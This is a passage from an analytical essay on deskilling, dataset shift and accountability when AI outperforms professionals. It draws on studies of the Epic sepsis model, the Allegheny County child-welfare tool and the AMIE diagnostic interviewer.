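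Experiments on learners can isolate the effect of AI better than the Polish study could, because researchers can randomly assign who uses it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Students who practised maths with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor did 48 percent better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17 percent worse on a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127 percent, and its users did not do detectably worse on the exam. Professionals can have the same problem with unfamiliar work. Shen and Tamkin found that software engineers who used AI while learning a new code library scored 17 percent lower on a quiz afterwards.

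Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people GPT-5 for 11 fraction problems, then took it away without warning for three more. These people solved 71 percent of the last three, versus 77 percent for people who never had it. Those who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65 percent, and those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent. Participants chose how to use the AI, so these groups may have differed in other ways, although they had done about equally well on a pretest. People are unlikely to forget fractions in 15 minutes, so the result probably reflects missed practice and reduced effort rather than the loss of an old skill.

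Other studies found that AI helped people learn. Fan reports that in a supervised experiment by Contractor and Reyes, access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, mostly among people who had asked it to explain concepts. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three endoscopists who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. Working unaided afterwards, the AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5 percent of patients and the others in 30.3 percent. The study covered 6,000 patients, but with only three doctors in each group, ordinary differences between doctors could easily explain the gap. *Comparison of artificial intelligence assisted training and traditional learning paths* pooled 12 randomized trials of clinical simulation training. AI-assisted training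 was better for surgery and other invasive procedures but made no significant difference for assessment and diagnosis, which matter more to someone checking an AI's diagnoses.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) provides longer-term evidence on programming, following 10,419 users of the practice site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI use predicted smaller gains in skill among people who seemed to use it instead of practising, but not among those who seemed to use it alongside practice. Yao inferred AI use from patterns such as unusually few failed attempts. Programmers' own accounts differ. Most of the junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) described learning through AI as shallower, whereas 36.9 percent of the 331 Microsoft developers surveyed for *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) described doing work previously beyond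 them. These accounts can't show what either group could do without AI.

The results seem to depend on whether the learner or the AI does the thinking, though Fan notes that no trial has directly randomized this. She concludes that the evidence doesn't support a population-wide claim in either direction. For legal work, the year-long study planned with the Los Angeles court could help answer this question if staff also review some files without the assistant.

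### Does the loss feed on itself?

Deskilling could reinforce itself. A reviewer who relies on AI gets less practice, so her skill weakens and she catches a smaller share of the AI's errors. That weakens the case for having a reviewer, and without the review she gets even less practice.

The hypothetical reviewer from the break-even example catches 40 percent of the AI's errors and spoils 5 percent of its right answers. If the AI is right 85 percent of the time, her review adds 1.75 points of accuracy. If her catch rate falls to 20 percent, her review subtracts 1.25 points, even though the AI hasn't improved. But a less skilled reviewer may also defer to the AI more. If she catches 20 percent of errors but spoils only half as many right answers, her review still adds about 0.9 points.

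Researchers have measured the link between less practice and weaker unaided skill, mostly among learners over short periods. The evidence that weaker skill makes reviewers worse at catching AI errors is indirect. The colonoscopy studies counted the growths doctors found without AI. They didn't measure how often doctors caught growths the AI had missed, and a doctor who finds fewer growths overall might still recognise the kind the AI tends to miss. The comparison between bird pictures and hotel reviews suggests that people who are good at a task are better at knowing when to trust an AI, but it didn't follow anyone whose skill had declined.

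The claim that worse reviewers will lead to less review is a prediction about how institutions will behave. The *JAMA* article already uses deskilling as an argument against human review, but that doesn't show that hospitals will act on it. Less review also needn't erode skill further, because approving an AI's outputs isn't the kind of practice that maintains skill. Bainbridge's operators got worse while they were monitoring. A hospital could therefore end a useless sign-off step without reducing useful practice, and could give doctors the time to work on cases unaided.

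### Keeping the skill or letting it go

Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that wasn't possible. A simple simulator can teach how a process normally behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Her final irony was that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

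Patients can be worse off when doctors practise without a useful AI. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in more patients with AI than without it. With a stored scan or a document, a trainee can record her own answer before seeing the AI's, and the patient still benefits from both. Working unaided some of the time may also not be enough for doctors to maintain their skill. In the Polish study, doctors did almost half of their later examinations without AI, and their detection rate still fell.

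For trainees, *Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests restricting AI until they have basic clinical competence, then monitoring their skills over time. Another option is to use tools that give hints instead of answers. According to *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), restricting answers can prevent loss of skill but hasn't yet made people better than those who learn without AI. Withholding too much can also backfire. Fan describes a semester-long trial in which novices who received only prompts to reflect often didn't act on them. To find out whether any of these methods worked, a hospital needs to test trainees without AI.

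Another reply is that people can give up skills they no longer need. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that people are often more capable with AI even if they have become less capable without it, and that research on earlier technologies mostly suggests they did not cause a general loss of skill. Bainbridge's analysis supports this reply in some cases. If a plant can shut itself down cheaply and safely, nobody needs to be able to take over. Similarly, a clinic can postpone a routine examination until its AI is working again.

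This argument fails when the AI is unavailable and the work can't wait, as with an aircraft in flight, or when the AI makes a mistake that only someone with the lost skill would notice. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) gave four language models written radiology scenarios that contained both a lung nodule and an unrelated life-threatening finding. When asked for all significant findings, the models reported the dangerous one almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, they mentioned it in only 8 to 53 percent of scenarios. A reviewer who checked only the AI's work-up of the nodule might approve the report. She would have to read the scan herself to notice the missing finding.

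The scenarios were artificial and some of the models are now old. In a smaller test, a separate AI with open-ended instructions also recovered every omitted finding, so a human reader isn't the only possible safeguard. A profession can safely lose a skill if another AI, a laboratory test or the patient's progress would reveal the same errors in time to act. But someone has to establish that these substitutes work, and that may require the skill. In the chest X-ray study, for example, five experienced specialists decided the right answers. Not every radiologist has to be able to do that, but a profession that lets the skill decline still needs to train some people who can.

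## Are people a safeguard when conditions change?

When an AI outperforms professionals, it does so on the cases that were tested. It may do worse if the patients, equipment or diseases change, and a common argument for human review is that a person would notice. Sometimes people do, as when nurses' complaints led one hospital to switch off an alarm system within a month, or when child-welfare workers resisted many of the wrong scores a faulty tool gave them. In other tests, people did no better than the AI on unfamiliar cases, or grew more confident in its wrong answers.

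### How conditions change

Medical researchers often call distribution shift "dataset shift". According to *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, it occurs when the joint probability of a model's inputs (x) and the outcomes it predicts (y) differs between the data that trained the model and the data it later meets. That joint probability has two parts:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

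P(x) is how common each kind of case is, and P(y | x) is how likely each outcome is for that kind of case.

A change in patients changes the distribution of inputs, P(x). *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an urban hospital that acquires primary care practices in a rural area and so starts admitting different people. New equipment can also change the inputs, even if the patients stay the same. One model for detecting hip fractures relied on which scanners and technicians had produced the X-rays, so it might be less accurate with a new scanner.

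When the meaning of a sign changes, so does P(y | x), the probability of an outcome y given the observed signs x. Fever can be a sign of bacterial sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but its meaning changed once COVID-19 had filled hospitals with feverish patients. A broken data feed, by contrast, corrupts the record of a case without changing the case itself. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, for example, database queries wrongly returned zeros to a tool that scores the risk to children.

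### Losing the lead without losing confidence

An AI can lose its lead over doctors when the mix of patients changes, even if the AI itself stays the same. In an invented example, an AI gets 95 percent of cases right in patients under 65 and 70 percent in older ones, while doctors get 85 percent right in both groups. At a hospital where one patient in ten is older, the AI would get 92.5 percent of cases right overall. At a hospital where half the patients are older, it would get 82.5 percent right, which is worse than the doctors.

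Models often become less accurate when they are used in a new setting. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 radiology algorithms, 81 percent of which were less accurate on data from elsewhere. Nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 of AUC (area under the curve). AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, so a loss of 0.1 is large. But these figures don't show how often the algorithms became less accurate than doctors, who may also find unfamiliar scans harder.

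The AI's confidence may not fall with its accuracy, because the model calculates both its answer and its confidence from the same inputs, using patterns from its training. If a fever added ten points to a patient's sepsis score in 2019, it still added ten in April 2020, even if fever was no longer as good a sign of sepsis. If a fault in the records turned a child's past investigations into zeros, the model would score that child like one with no history. Selective review can therefore fail when people need it most, because the AI still decides the cases where it is confident but wrong.

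### The Epic sepsis model

The Epic Sepsis Model is old and simple, but its failures are unusually well documented. The software company Epic released it in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic based it on records from 2013 to 2015 at three health systems. The model is a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts from a patient's record to produce a risk score.

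Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) found an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model raised alerts in 18 percent of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67 percent. Clinicians had given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the 843 patients it identified, so in most of those cases they didn't need the warning.

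Distribution shift explains only part of this. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, blames the way Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. Singh says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition isn't the one that matters to patients.

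A later study used the same clinical definition at every site, so it better shows how much the hospital matters. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found that the original model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across four health systems. Its replacement, which each system first tuned on its own records, scored between 0.82 and 0.92. Even then, catching 60 percent of sepsis cases required an alert threshold of 14 out of 100 at one system and 37 at another. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients than it expected, or raise far more false alarms.

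Academic researchers measured the original model's weakness by comparing its scores with what later happened to patients. They published their findings in June 2021, about three years after Epic released the model. Its use continued after publication, and more than 100 organisations still had it in August 2025.

People noticed a different problem with the same model much faster. In April 2020, nurses at the University of Michigan reported too many sepsis alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later confirmed in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* that alerts had surged. Across the 24 hospitals, they rose from 953 to 1,363 a day between the third week before the first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, although the number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634.

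The nurses were right about the number of alerts, but that doesn't prove the alerts had become less accurate. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee that switched the model off, attribute the surge to dataset shift. Wong, Cao and colleagues, who didn't measure accuracy, are more cautious and point out that hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left sicker patients on the wards. Pausing the alerts may still have been sensible, since even accurate alerts can disrupt an understaffed ward.

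The difference between three weeks and three years probably has a lot to do with what staff could see. A nurse interrupted by a hundred false alarms will complain, but when an alarm fails to sound, she has nothing to complain about. If the patient later turns out to have sepsis, staff can treat it without looking up the score the model gave that morning. People working case by case are therefore a better safeguard against an AI that starts flagging too much than against one that misses things.

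### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

The best evidence that people can correct a malfunctioning system comes from Allegheny County. In August 2016, the county introduced a tool to help hotline staff decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. The tool uses official records to score each call from 1 to 20. If it estimates a high enough risk that a child will have to leave home, it labels the investigation mandatory, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip it.

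The zeros in the data feed made some of these scores wrong, though most were still close to correct. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions up to December 2017. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60 percent of those whose risk the tool had understated, compared with about 30 percent of the others. They also seem to have chosen well, since after a visit the agency accepted more than half of the understated cases for services, compared with 15 percent of the rest.

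Workers coped less well with overstated risk. They investigated 66 percent of all calls labelled mandatory, and 57 percent of those the tool had mislabelled as mandatory. The second rate is lower, as it should be, but most of the mislabelled calls were still investigated. Among calls with lower scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no such clear sign that workers corrected for overstated risk.

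Besides seeing the score, the workers had heard the call and could look up the family in the county's records, where the history that reached the tool as zeros was still correct. They had also learned to judge calls before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether staff hired later would do as well.

This doesn't show that the workers recognised the fault. Someone who always gives some weight to the call and the records will depart from wrong scores more often than from right ones, even without suspecting the tool is broken. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have detected the glitch if the tool had displayed the figures behind each score, which implies that they hadn't detected it. The workers' overrides protected individual children, but the queries kept returning zeros for later calls.

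The same independence has a drawback when the tool works. After the tool was introduced, workers turned down 29 percent of the calls that would have been mandatory on the corrected scores. Some of those decisions may have been right, because workers have to consider more than estimated risk. The study shows that workers limited the damage from a faulty tool, but it can't show whether they would improve on a working one, because it measures their decisions mainly against the scores the tool should have given.

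### When the change affects people too

The fault in Allegheny County was easy for people to withstand because it damaged the tool's information but not theirs. Other changes make the work harder for both people and AI. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) tested whether people would help more when an AI was given unfamiliar cases. They trained simple models on defendants aged about 25 or over and tested them on younger ones as well. They trained another model to identify people's professions from online biographies of at least 281 characters, then gave it shorter ones. Each of the three tasks had 1,296 online participants.

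The table shows how often people and the AI were right when each worked alone.

| Task | People, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | AI, familiar cases | AI, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a defendant break the terms of pretrial release? | 60.9% | 55.9% | 68.4% | 55.0% |
| Will a defendant reoffend within two years? | 60.0% | 54.5% | 65.5% | 56.1% |
| What is this person's profession? | 63.5% | 68.4% | 84.1% | 76.6% |

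The AI did worse on unfamiliar cases in all three tasks. On the younger defendants, people also did about five points worse, but the AI's performance fell further, so it lost most or all of its lead.

Other participants saw the AI's predictions and explanations. They did significantly worse than the AI alone on familiar cases in every task. On unfamiliar cases, they roughly matched it in the two crime tasks and did significantly worse in the biography task. No version of the AI's help made people significantly better than the AI alone. Liu and colleagues had split the data to make the AI's accuracy fall as far as possible, which should have made it easier for people to improve on the AI.

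In the crime tasks, people followed the AI's wrong predictions less often when the defendants were unfamiliar, which is some sign of the alertness that defenders of review hope for. With the biographies, though, people agreed with the AI more often on the unfamiliar ones, where it was less accurate. Many participants found the AI more useful when they could alter a defendant's details and watch the prediction change, but their accuracy didn't improve.

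These participants were not judges or probation officers, and in each crime task they had only the same seven facts as the AI. A judge who had read the whole file might do better. But that advantage would come from the extra information in the file, and the judge would need time to read it.

Looking for independent information doesn't always help. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that a version of GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always, then had them check its answers by researching online. This made them more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. They lacked expertise in the subjects, and people who already believe an answer may mostly notice the pages that support it. In a separate experiment, reading arguments for both possible answers made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but it gave no overall advantage.

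Professionals can be misled too. Finlayson and colleagues describe a computer aid for reading mammograms that made radiologists less likely to detect cancer because they relied on it too much. If a change in conditions makes such an aid miss more tumours, a radiologist who depends on its marks will also miss more.

All of these systems are old. A current language model that read the call notes and the family's record might notice that the caller described three earlier investigations while the record listed none, which would remove part of the Allegheny workers' advantage. But a model may not mention a problem outside its instructions, as when the models working up a lung nodule left out a life-threatening finding on the same scan. An organisation that expects the AI to report inconsistencies should ask it to look for them and test it on records that contain some.

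### Watching the totals

Some shifts don't show up in any single case. Suppose a lender's model expects 2 percent of approved borrowers to default, but the economy changes and 4 percent do. A loan officer who approved 50 loans would see about two defaults instead of one, which could easily be bad luck. Across 10,000 loans, about 400 borrowers would default instead of 200. If borrowers default independently, chance alone would usually move the expected 200 by only 15 or so. An analyst with the totals could be almost certain that something had changed, even if every officer had reviewed every application carefully.

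The lender would still find out late, because borrowers take months to default. Monitoring inputs is faster. In Allegheny County, the fault raised the share of records with a zero in a given field. Anyone comparing that share with earlier months might have noticed the jump without knowing what had happened to any of the children. No worker could have spotted the fault from one family's record, because many families really do have no history with the agency.

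Counting a model's outputs is also a quick way to notice a change. In the week of a hospital's first COVID-19 case, about 9 percent of patients in the 24-hospital study set off a sepsis alert each day. The share rose to 11 percent after one week, 15 percent after two and 21 percent after three. The number of alerts hardly changed in the first of those weeks because there were fewer patients. Nurses would have had little reason to complain yet, but someone watching the percentage could have started asking questions.

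An increase in total alerts could mean a worse model or sicker patients, and somebody has to examine individual cases to find out which. Totals can also hide a failure that affects a small group, or one in which extra false alarms and extra misses cancel out. Finlayson and colleagues therefore recommend that a hospital committee track the model's inputs, outputs and accuracy, and that clinicians report changes the committee might not see, such as a new scanner or predictions that no longer match their own judgment. The committee also has to make reporting easy and tell clinicians what it did in response, since people may stop reporting problems if nothing seems to happen.

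The committee is on the loop, so nobody has to approve each output, and software can do much of the counting. But the committee needs the power to stop the system. Michigan's committee could switch off the sepsis alerts for the whole hospital, whereas an Allegheny worker could override the tool only on the call in front of her, and needed a supervisor's approval if the tool had labelled that call mandatory.

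### Review as insurance

People are a good safeguard against a shift if they have information that the shift hasn't damaged, a visible sign of the failure, and a way to reach someone who can stop the system. The Allegheny workers had the information but apparently no visible sign of the failure. The Michigan nurses had all three. Liu's participants had neither separate information nor a visible sign, so their poor results are unsurprising.

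Even a good safeguard may do more harm than good if it runs all year. The hypothetical reviewer catches 40 percent of the AI's errors and spoils 5 percent of its right answers. If a shift cuts the AI's accuracy to 70 percent, her review raises it by 8.5 points, but when the AI is working normally at 99 percent, her review lowers it by 4.55 points. The AI would have to be in its failed state about 35 percent of the time for the gains to offset the losses. If the failure were so obvious that she caught 80 percent of the errors, the figure would still be about 18 percent.

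For an AI that is normally 90 percent accurate, review lowers accuracy by only half a percentage point while the AI is working properly. Review therefore improves accuracy overall if the AI spends more than about 6 percent of the time in its failed state, or roughly 20 days a year. An organisation that expects errors during a failure to be especially harmful could set an even lower threshold. So reviewing everything as insurance is reasonable when the AI's lead is small and its failures are hard to detect by other means, but the case for it gets much weaker as the AI improves.

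A cheaper arrangement would be to let the AI work alone in normal times, have professionals judge a small random sample of cases without seeing its answers, and bring back full review if their disagreements with the AI suddenly increase. The blind sample would give early warning of cases the AI misses without anyone noticing, which took years to measure at Michigan, without letting reviewers change the AI's correct answers to wrong ones. This would work only while the hospital still had enough people who could judge cases unaided, both for the sample and for a return to full review.

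## What do professionals contribute that accuracy scores leave out?

An accuracy test supplies a question and the facts needed to answer it. In ordinary work, a professional often has to find both, and then deal with a person who may be frightened, stubborn or short of money. Defenders of human review are right that test scores leave out much of this work. Most of what the scores leave out is a reason to have a professional present, but only some of it is a reason to let her overrule the AI.

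### Getting the facts from the patient

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, the *JAMA* essay against human review, singled out a book by Robert Wachter. The essay was partly an answer to his prediction that physicians with AI would provide the best care and AI alone would be medicine's "economy class". Wachter responded in August 2026 with the post *On Straw Men and Doormen*. He agreed that AI will often beat humans at diagnosis and management when it receives "a curated set of facts". But he argued that patients usually don't know which facts are important, so a physician has to draw them out by asking many questions.

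He relied on an Oxford study by Bean and colleagues (2026), in which laypeople who used a chatbot to diagnose a medical case did much worse than the chatbot did when given the written case directly. The participants were passing on someone else's case, so Emanuel and Baker-Butler say, in the reply Wachter published on 2 September, that the study proves only that laypeople shouldn't stand between patients and AI.

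That goes too far. The Oxford participants were given the case, whereas real patients have to decide for themselves what to mention, so the study may exaggerate some communication failures and miss others.

A good interviewer can make up for this by asking the right questions. Besides Zeltzer's study of real patient visits, Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite a test of the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), a Google system that interviews patients by text. Actors played the patients, and expert physicians judged how well AMIE and human physicians gathered each part of the history. The table gives the reply's figures for how often the judges rated each favourably.

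| Part of the history | AMIE | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's complaint | 97% | 50% |
| Symptoms elsewhere in the body | 88% | 35% |
| Past illnesses | 85% | 50% |
| Medication | 68% | 45% |
| Family history | 50% | 21% |

These gaps are far too large to be due to chance. But they are gaps in ratings of interviews with actors, who are easier to interview than real patients. An actor has a prepared story and no reason to hide any of it, whereas a patient may be embarrassed, confused or wrong about what happened.

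In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), AMIE interviewed 100 patients in the days before their urgent-care appointments at a Boston clinic, and 98 of them then saw a clinician there. Eight weeks later, physicians worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the medical records. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses had included the final one, or something very close, for 88 of the 98 patients, and had ranked it first for 55. Physicians who compared AMIE's lists and treatment plans with the clinicians', without being told which were which, found them similar in overall quality but rated the clinicians' plans significantly more practical and cost-effective.

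AMIE can evidently get a usable history from a real patient, which weakens Wachter's objection. The study doesn't show whether it gets a better history than a doctor would, because there was no comparison group of patients interviewed only by a doctor. The diagnostic score may also overstate AMIE's accuracy, because no test confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients, and the clinician who made it may have read AMIE's list first.

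The patients were also fairly easy cases. Each had a single complaint, and clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies. The researchers excluded mental health complaints and patients who couldn't use a computer for the chat. A supervising physician watched every conversation and never had to stop one, although one supervisor corrected AMIE for describing a past operation as upcoming.

Wachter now expects AI to learn to assemble an accurate picture of a messy case, but he still disputes how much of a physician's work would then remain.

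### The doorman fallacy

Wachter compares physicians to hotel doormen, drawing on *Alchemy*, a book by the advertising executive Rory Sutherland. In the version of the story told in Infostart's *A portás, akit nem lett volna szabad kirúgni* (2026), a hotel manager calculates that a revolving door would cost less than a doorman. Replacing him lowers the wage bill, but bookings fall because he also greeted guests by name, called taxis and recommended restaurants. The doorman fallacy is to define a job by its most visible task and assume that a machine that does that task can do the whole job.

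Radiology is a popular example. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted in 2016 that the profession would cease to exist by 2021, and said that nobody should train any more radiologists. In *Fool's Expertise*, the software engineer Cantrill (2026) says Hinton was wrong because he never asked what radiologists do besides interpreting images. That may partly explain why the profession survived. But even the *JAMA* authors accept that AI alone hasn't reliably beaten physicians at radiology, so radiologists may have kept their jobs partly because they are still good at the visible task of interpreting images. A better test of the doorman argument would be a profession in which AI clearly outperformed people at the visible task.

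Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that keeping doormen, unlike keeping physicians in the loop, doesn't cause deaths. They say physicians misdiagnose about 12 million cases a year, and 15 to 35 percent of older people living outside institutions receive drugs inappropriate for their age. They compare a physician in the loop to a person driving a car with automatic safety features. By their account, such cars still kill 70 percent more people than Waymo's driverless cars would.

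The figures on medical mistakes come from ordinary practice, so they don't measure the harm physicians would do by reviewing a superior AI. They also don't count the deaths physicians prevent. Still, the reply is right that the analogy has a real weakness, since a doctor who overrules a correct diagnosis can do far more damage than a doorman can.

The driving comparison can be extended to a person who doesn't drive. Human drivers cause crashes because they control the car. If a taxi company put an attendant in each driverless car to help disabled passengers in and out, but gave the attendant no controls, the attendant would be valuable to those passengers and wouldn't cause crashes by bad driving. Wachter's argument supports having the attendant, and the argument about deaths is an objection to giving the attendant a steering wheel, so one can accept both arguments.

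A doctor may contribute something that justifies her presence but not a power to overrule the AI's diagnosis. Anyone defending that power has to show that she would do that part of her job worse without it.

### Bad news and good advice

A doctor can break bad news well without having made the diagnosis, as doctors already do when a laboratory finds the cancer. AI may help doctors prepare for these conversations. Jonathan Chen, the senior author of the first chatbot trial, sometimes has to discuss with a dying patient whether to insert a feeding tube. Kolata (2026) reports in *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question* that he rehearses with a chatbot, playing the patient while it plays the doctor and then swapping roles, before he talks to the patient himself.

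Some patients may prefer a chatbot. Infostart describes a study by Ayers and colleagues in which professional judges preferred a chatbot's answers to doctors' answers 79 percent of the time and found them much more empathetic. The bioethicist John Lantos writes that during his serious illness, his doctors were excellent at skilled, high-tech interventions, but chatbots were better at helping him understand what was happening. According to KevinMD (2026), even Wachter has suggested that the doctor–patient relationship may be easier to replace than physicians believe. One man's illness and a set of ratings can't establish what most people want at the bedside, but they are a reason not to assume that warmth will always be a human advantage.

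If patients do want a person, a nurse who knows them might do just as well as a physician. A hospital that relied on nurses for this could keep a human in the room and drop the physician's veto, possibly at lower cost.

A kind reply can still be medically wrong. Infostart cites research by Bitterman and colleagues on AI-drafted replies to cancer patients, in which 7.7 percent of the drafts could have caused severe harm if doctors had sent them unedited. Editing a draft's medical content means overruling the AI, so its value depends on how many dangerous errors doctors catch and how many correct statements they make wrong. Softening a blunt sentence without changing its meaning doesn't involve that tradeoff.

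Most test scores understate how much persuasion matters to health, because a correct prescription does nothing for a patient who doesn't take it. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji argues that medicine's long experience with quality improvement is a reason for caution about the *JAMA* essay's prediction. Quality improvement distinguishes process measures, such as whether a doctor prescribed the recommended drug, from outcome measures, such as whether the patient got better. Most comparisons of doctors and AI measure something closer to process.

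In an invented example, an AI gives the right advice to 92 of 100 patients, but only 60 percent of patients follow advice from an AI. A doctor gives the right advice to 85, and 80 percent follow hers. About 55 patients would receive and follow the right advice from the AI, compared with 68 from the doctor, so the less accurate adviser does more good. But if the doctor passed on the AI's advice and persuaded patients just as well, the number would be about 74. Her persuasiveness is therefore a strong reason to involve her, though it does little to justify letting her change the advice.

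The example assumes that people persuade patients better than AI does, which researchers would have to measure. It also assumes that the doctor is equally convincing when the advice isn't hers. A patient may well ask whether she agrees with it. If she says no, many patients will refuse the treatment, so she will have something close to a veto even if the hospital doesn't let her change the AI's recommendation in the record. The hospital could remove that influence only by asking her to conceal her opinion.

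### What the client wants

Even a perfect forecast doesn't settle what someone should do. Suppose an AI advises an investor to buy shares because they have the best expected return over 20 years. A financial adviser learns that the investor hopes to buy a house in two years and would panic if the market fell. The plan has to change, although the forecast may be sound. The adviser supplied a missing goal, but an AI that asked about her plans might have found it too.

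For a patient with a two-centimetre lung nodule, the best next step depends partly on how long he expects to live and whether he will come back for more scans. If he doesn't want a biopsy, somebody must be able to cancel it. The doctor can do this on his behalf, but the authority comes from the patient. Neither of them needs to change the AI's estimate of the chance of cancer to cancel the biopsy.

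Negotiation can also work this way. Suppose an AI estimates that a court would award a client $80,000. Her lawyer learns that the other side badly wants to avoid publicity and gets $90,000. Or the lawyer learns that the client needs money immediately and settles for $70,000 with her consent. In both cases the lawyer gets a better result by using information about people, without changing the AI's estimate. If the lawyer could raise that estimate to $120,000 because she felt confident, she might talk her client out of a good offer.

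Clinicians need more authority when they do physical work. In its summary of the *JAMA* essay, epocrates notes that procedures will keep clinicians involved however good AI becomes at cognitive tasks. A surgeon who finds something the scan didn't show must be able to stop or change course at once, because waiting for a new recommendation could be dangerous. Her authority over her own actions, based on what she can now see, doesn't imply that she should have been able to overrule the AI's reading of the scan the day before.

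A physical examination is seldom as urgent. A doctor who feels a hard lump that the AI has no record of can enter it and ask for a new assessment. She needs the power to add to the record and to delay treatment until the AI has taken the lump into account, but she doesn't need the power to substitute her own diagnosis.

### Noticing the wrong question

The best medical argument for letting human reviewers intervene comes from cases in which the AI correctly answers the wrong question. Sensible Medicine's *When Evidence Fails Context* describes a study in which actors with hidden recorders visited physicians in Chicago. One actor complained that his asthma was getting worse despite his inhaler. In the script, he wasn't using it as prescribed because he had lost his job and could no longer afford it. He didn't volunteer that he couldn't afford the inhaler, but he did mention that life had been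 tough since he lost his job.

An AI that knew only that the patient had an inhaler and was getting worse might recommend a stronger drug, and a grader with the same facts might mark that as right. A doctor who followed up on the hint would learn that he needed a cheaper inhaler. She would also need to be able to stop the order for the stronger drug.

Only about one in five clinicians in the study provided the right care. One told the patient he was sorry to hear about the job, remarked on the economy and asked about allergies. Time pressure probably explains some of this. In a follow-up study, physicians did better after feedback on recordings of their visits. Even so, it isn't safe to assume that doctors reliably notice the wrong question just because they are in a position to.

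AI interviews can bring up such problems too. In the Boston study, two patients told AMIE they wanted to discuss something other than the complaint on their chart. One problem involved pregnancy and the other mental health, so the researchers excluded both patients under the study's rules. The results therefore don't show how well AMIE would have handled these problems.

The doctor in the asthma case needs the power to stop the order and send the case back with a new fact, but not to overrule the AI on facts it already has. Suppose 5 in every 100 patients have a hidden problem of this kind and doctors notice it in one of the five, so one patient in 100 benefits. If doctors can also overrule the AI whenever they disagree with it, and wrongly do so for one of the other 95 patients, they harm as many patients as they help. Letting them reopen a case only by adding or correcting a fact would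 keep most of the benefit and prevent many of the mistakes.

Such a rule would also block some good decisions. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is seriously ill before she can say why. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County protected children from wrong scores, apparently without realising the tool had a fault. A hospital could allow for this by letting staff pause a case and request a second opinion without giving a reason, provided the delay wouldn't endanger the patient. If staff still disagreed with the AI after it had considered everything they could tell it, accuracy would justify giving them the final say only if they were right often enough in those disagreements.

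A jury is different because part of its purpose is to be able to depart from the expected verdict. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #191*, argues that juries exist to check the legal system, protect the innocent and keep the law from being applied too literally. He says judges would do much better if the aim were accuracy. He would let jurors consult AI and override it, as long as they did so deliberately. A jury that had to accept an AI's verdict couldn't act as a check on the legal system, however accurate the AI was.

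This argument is about who should hold power over a defendant, so a better accuracy score can't refute it. It doesn't easily apply to a doctor's veto over a diagnosis, because patients seldom need protection from a correct diagnosis. They may need protection from treatment they don't want, but for that they need a right to refuse it themselves.

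## Who is accountable when the AI is the better judge?

Many people who accept that an AI is more accurate than a professional still want a professional to approve its decisions, because they want someone to be accountable. Being accountable can mean explaining the decision, being able to change it, compensating anyone it injures, or taking the blame. Most of these don't require a person to review every case.

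### Four kinds of accountability

Suppose an AI working alone tells a patient that her thyroid nodule is harmless, and a year later it turns out to be cancer.

A patient whose cancer the AI missed will probably want an explanation. Hospital staff could look up which images the AI received, what score it gave them and how often it misses cancers like hers, even if no one on staff had approved the original result. A doctor who had signed that result without reading it couldn't tell her any more.

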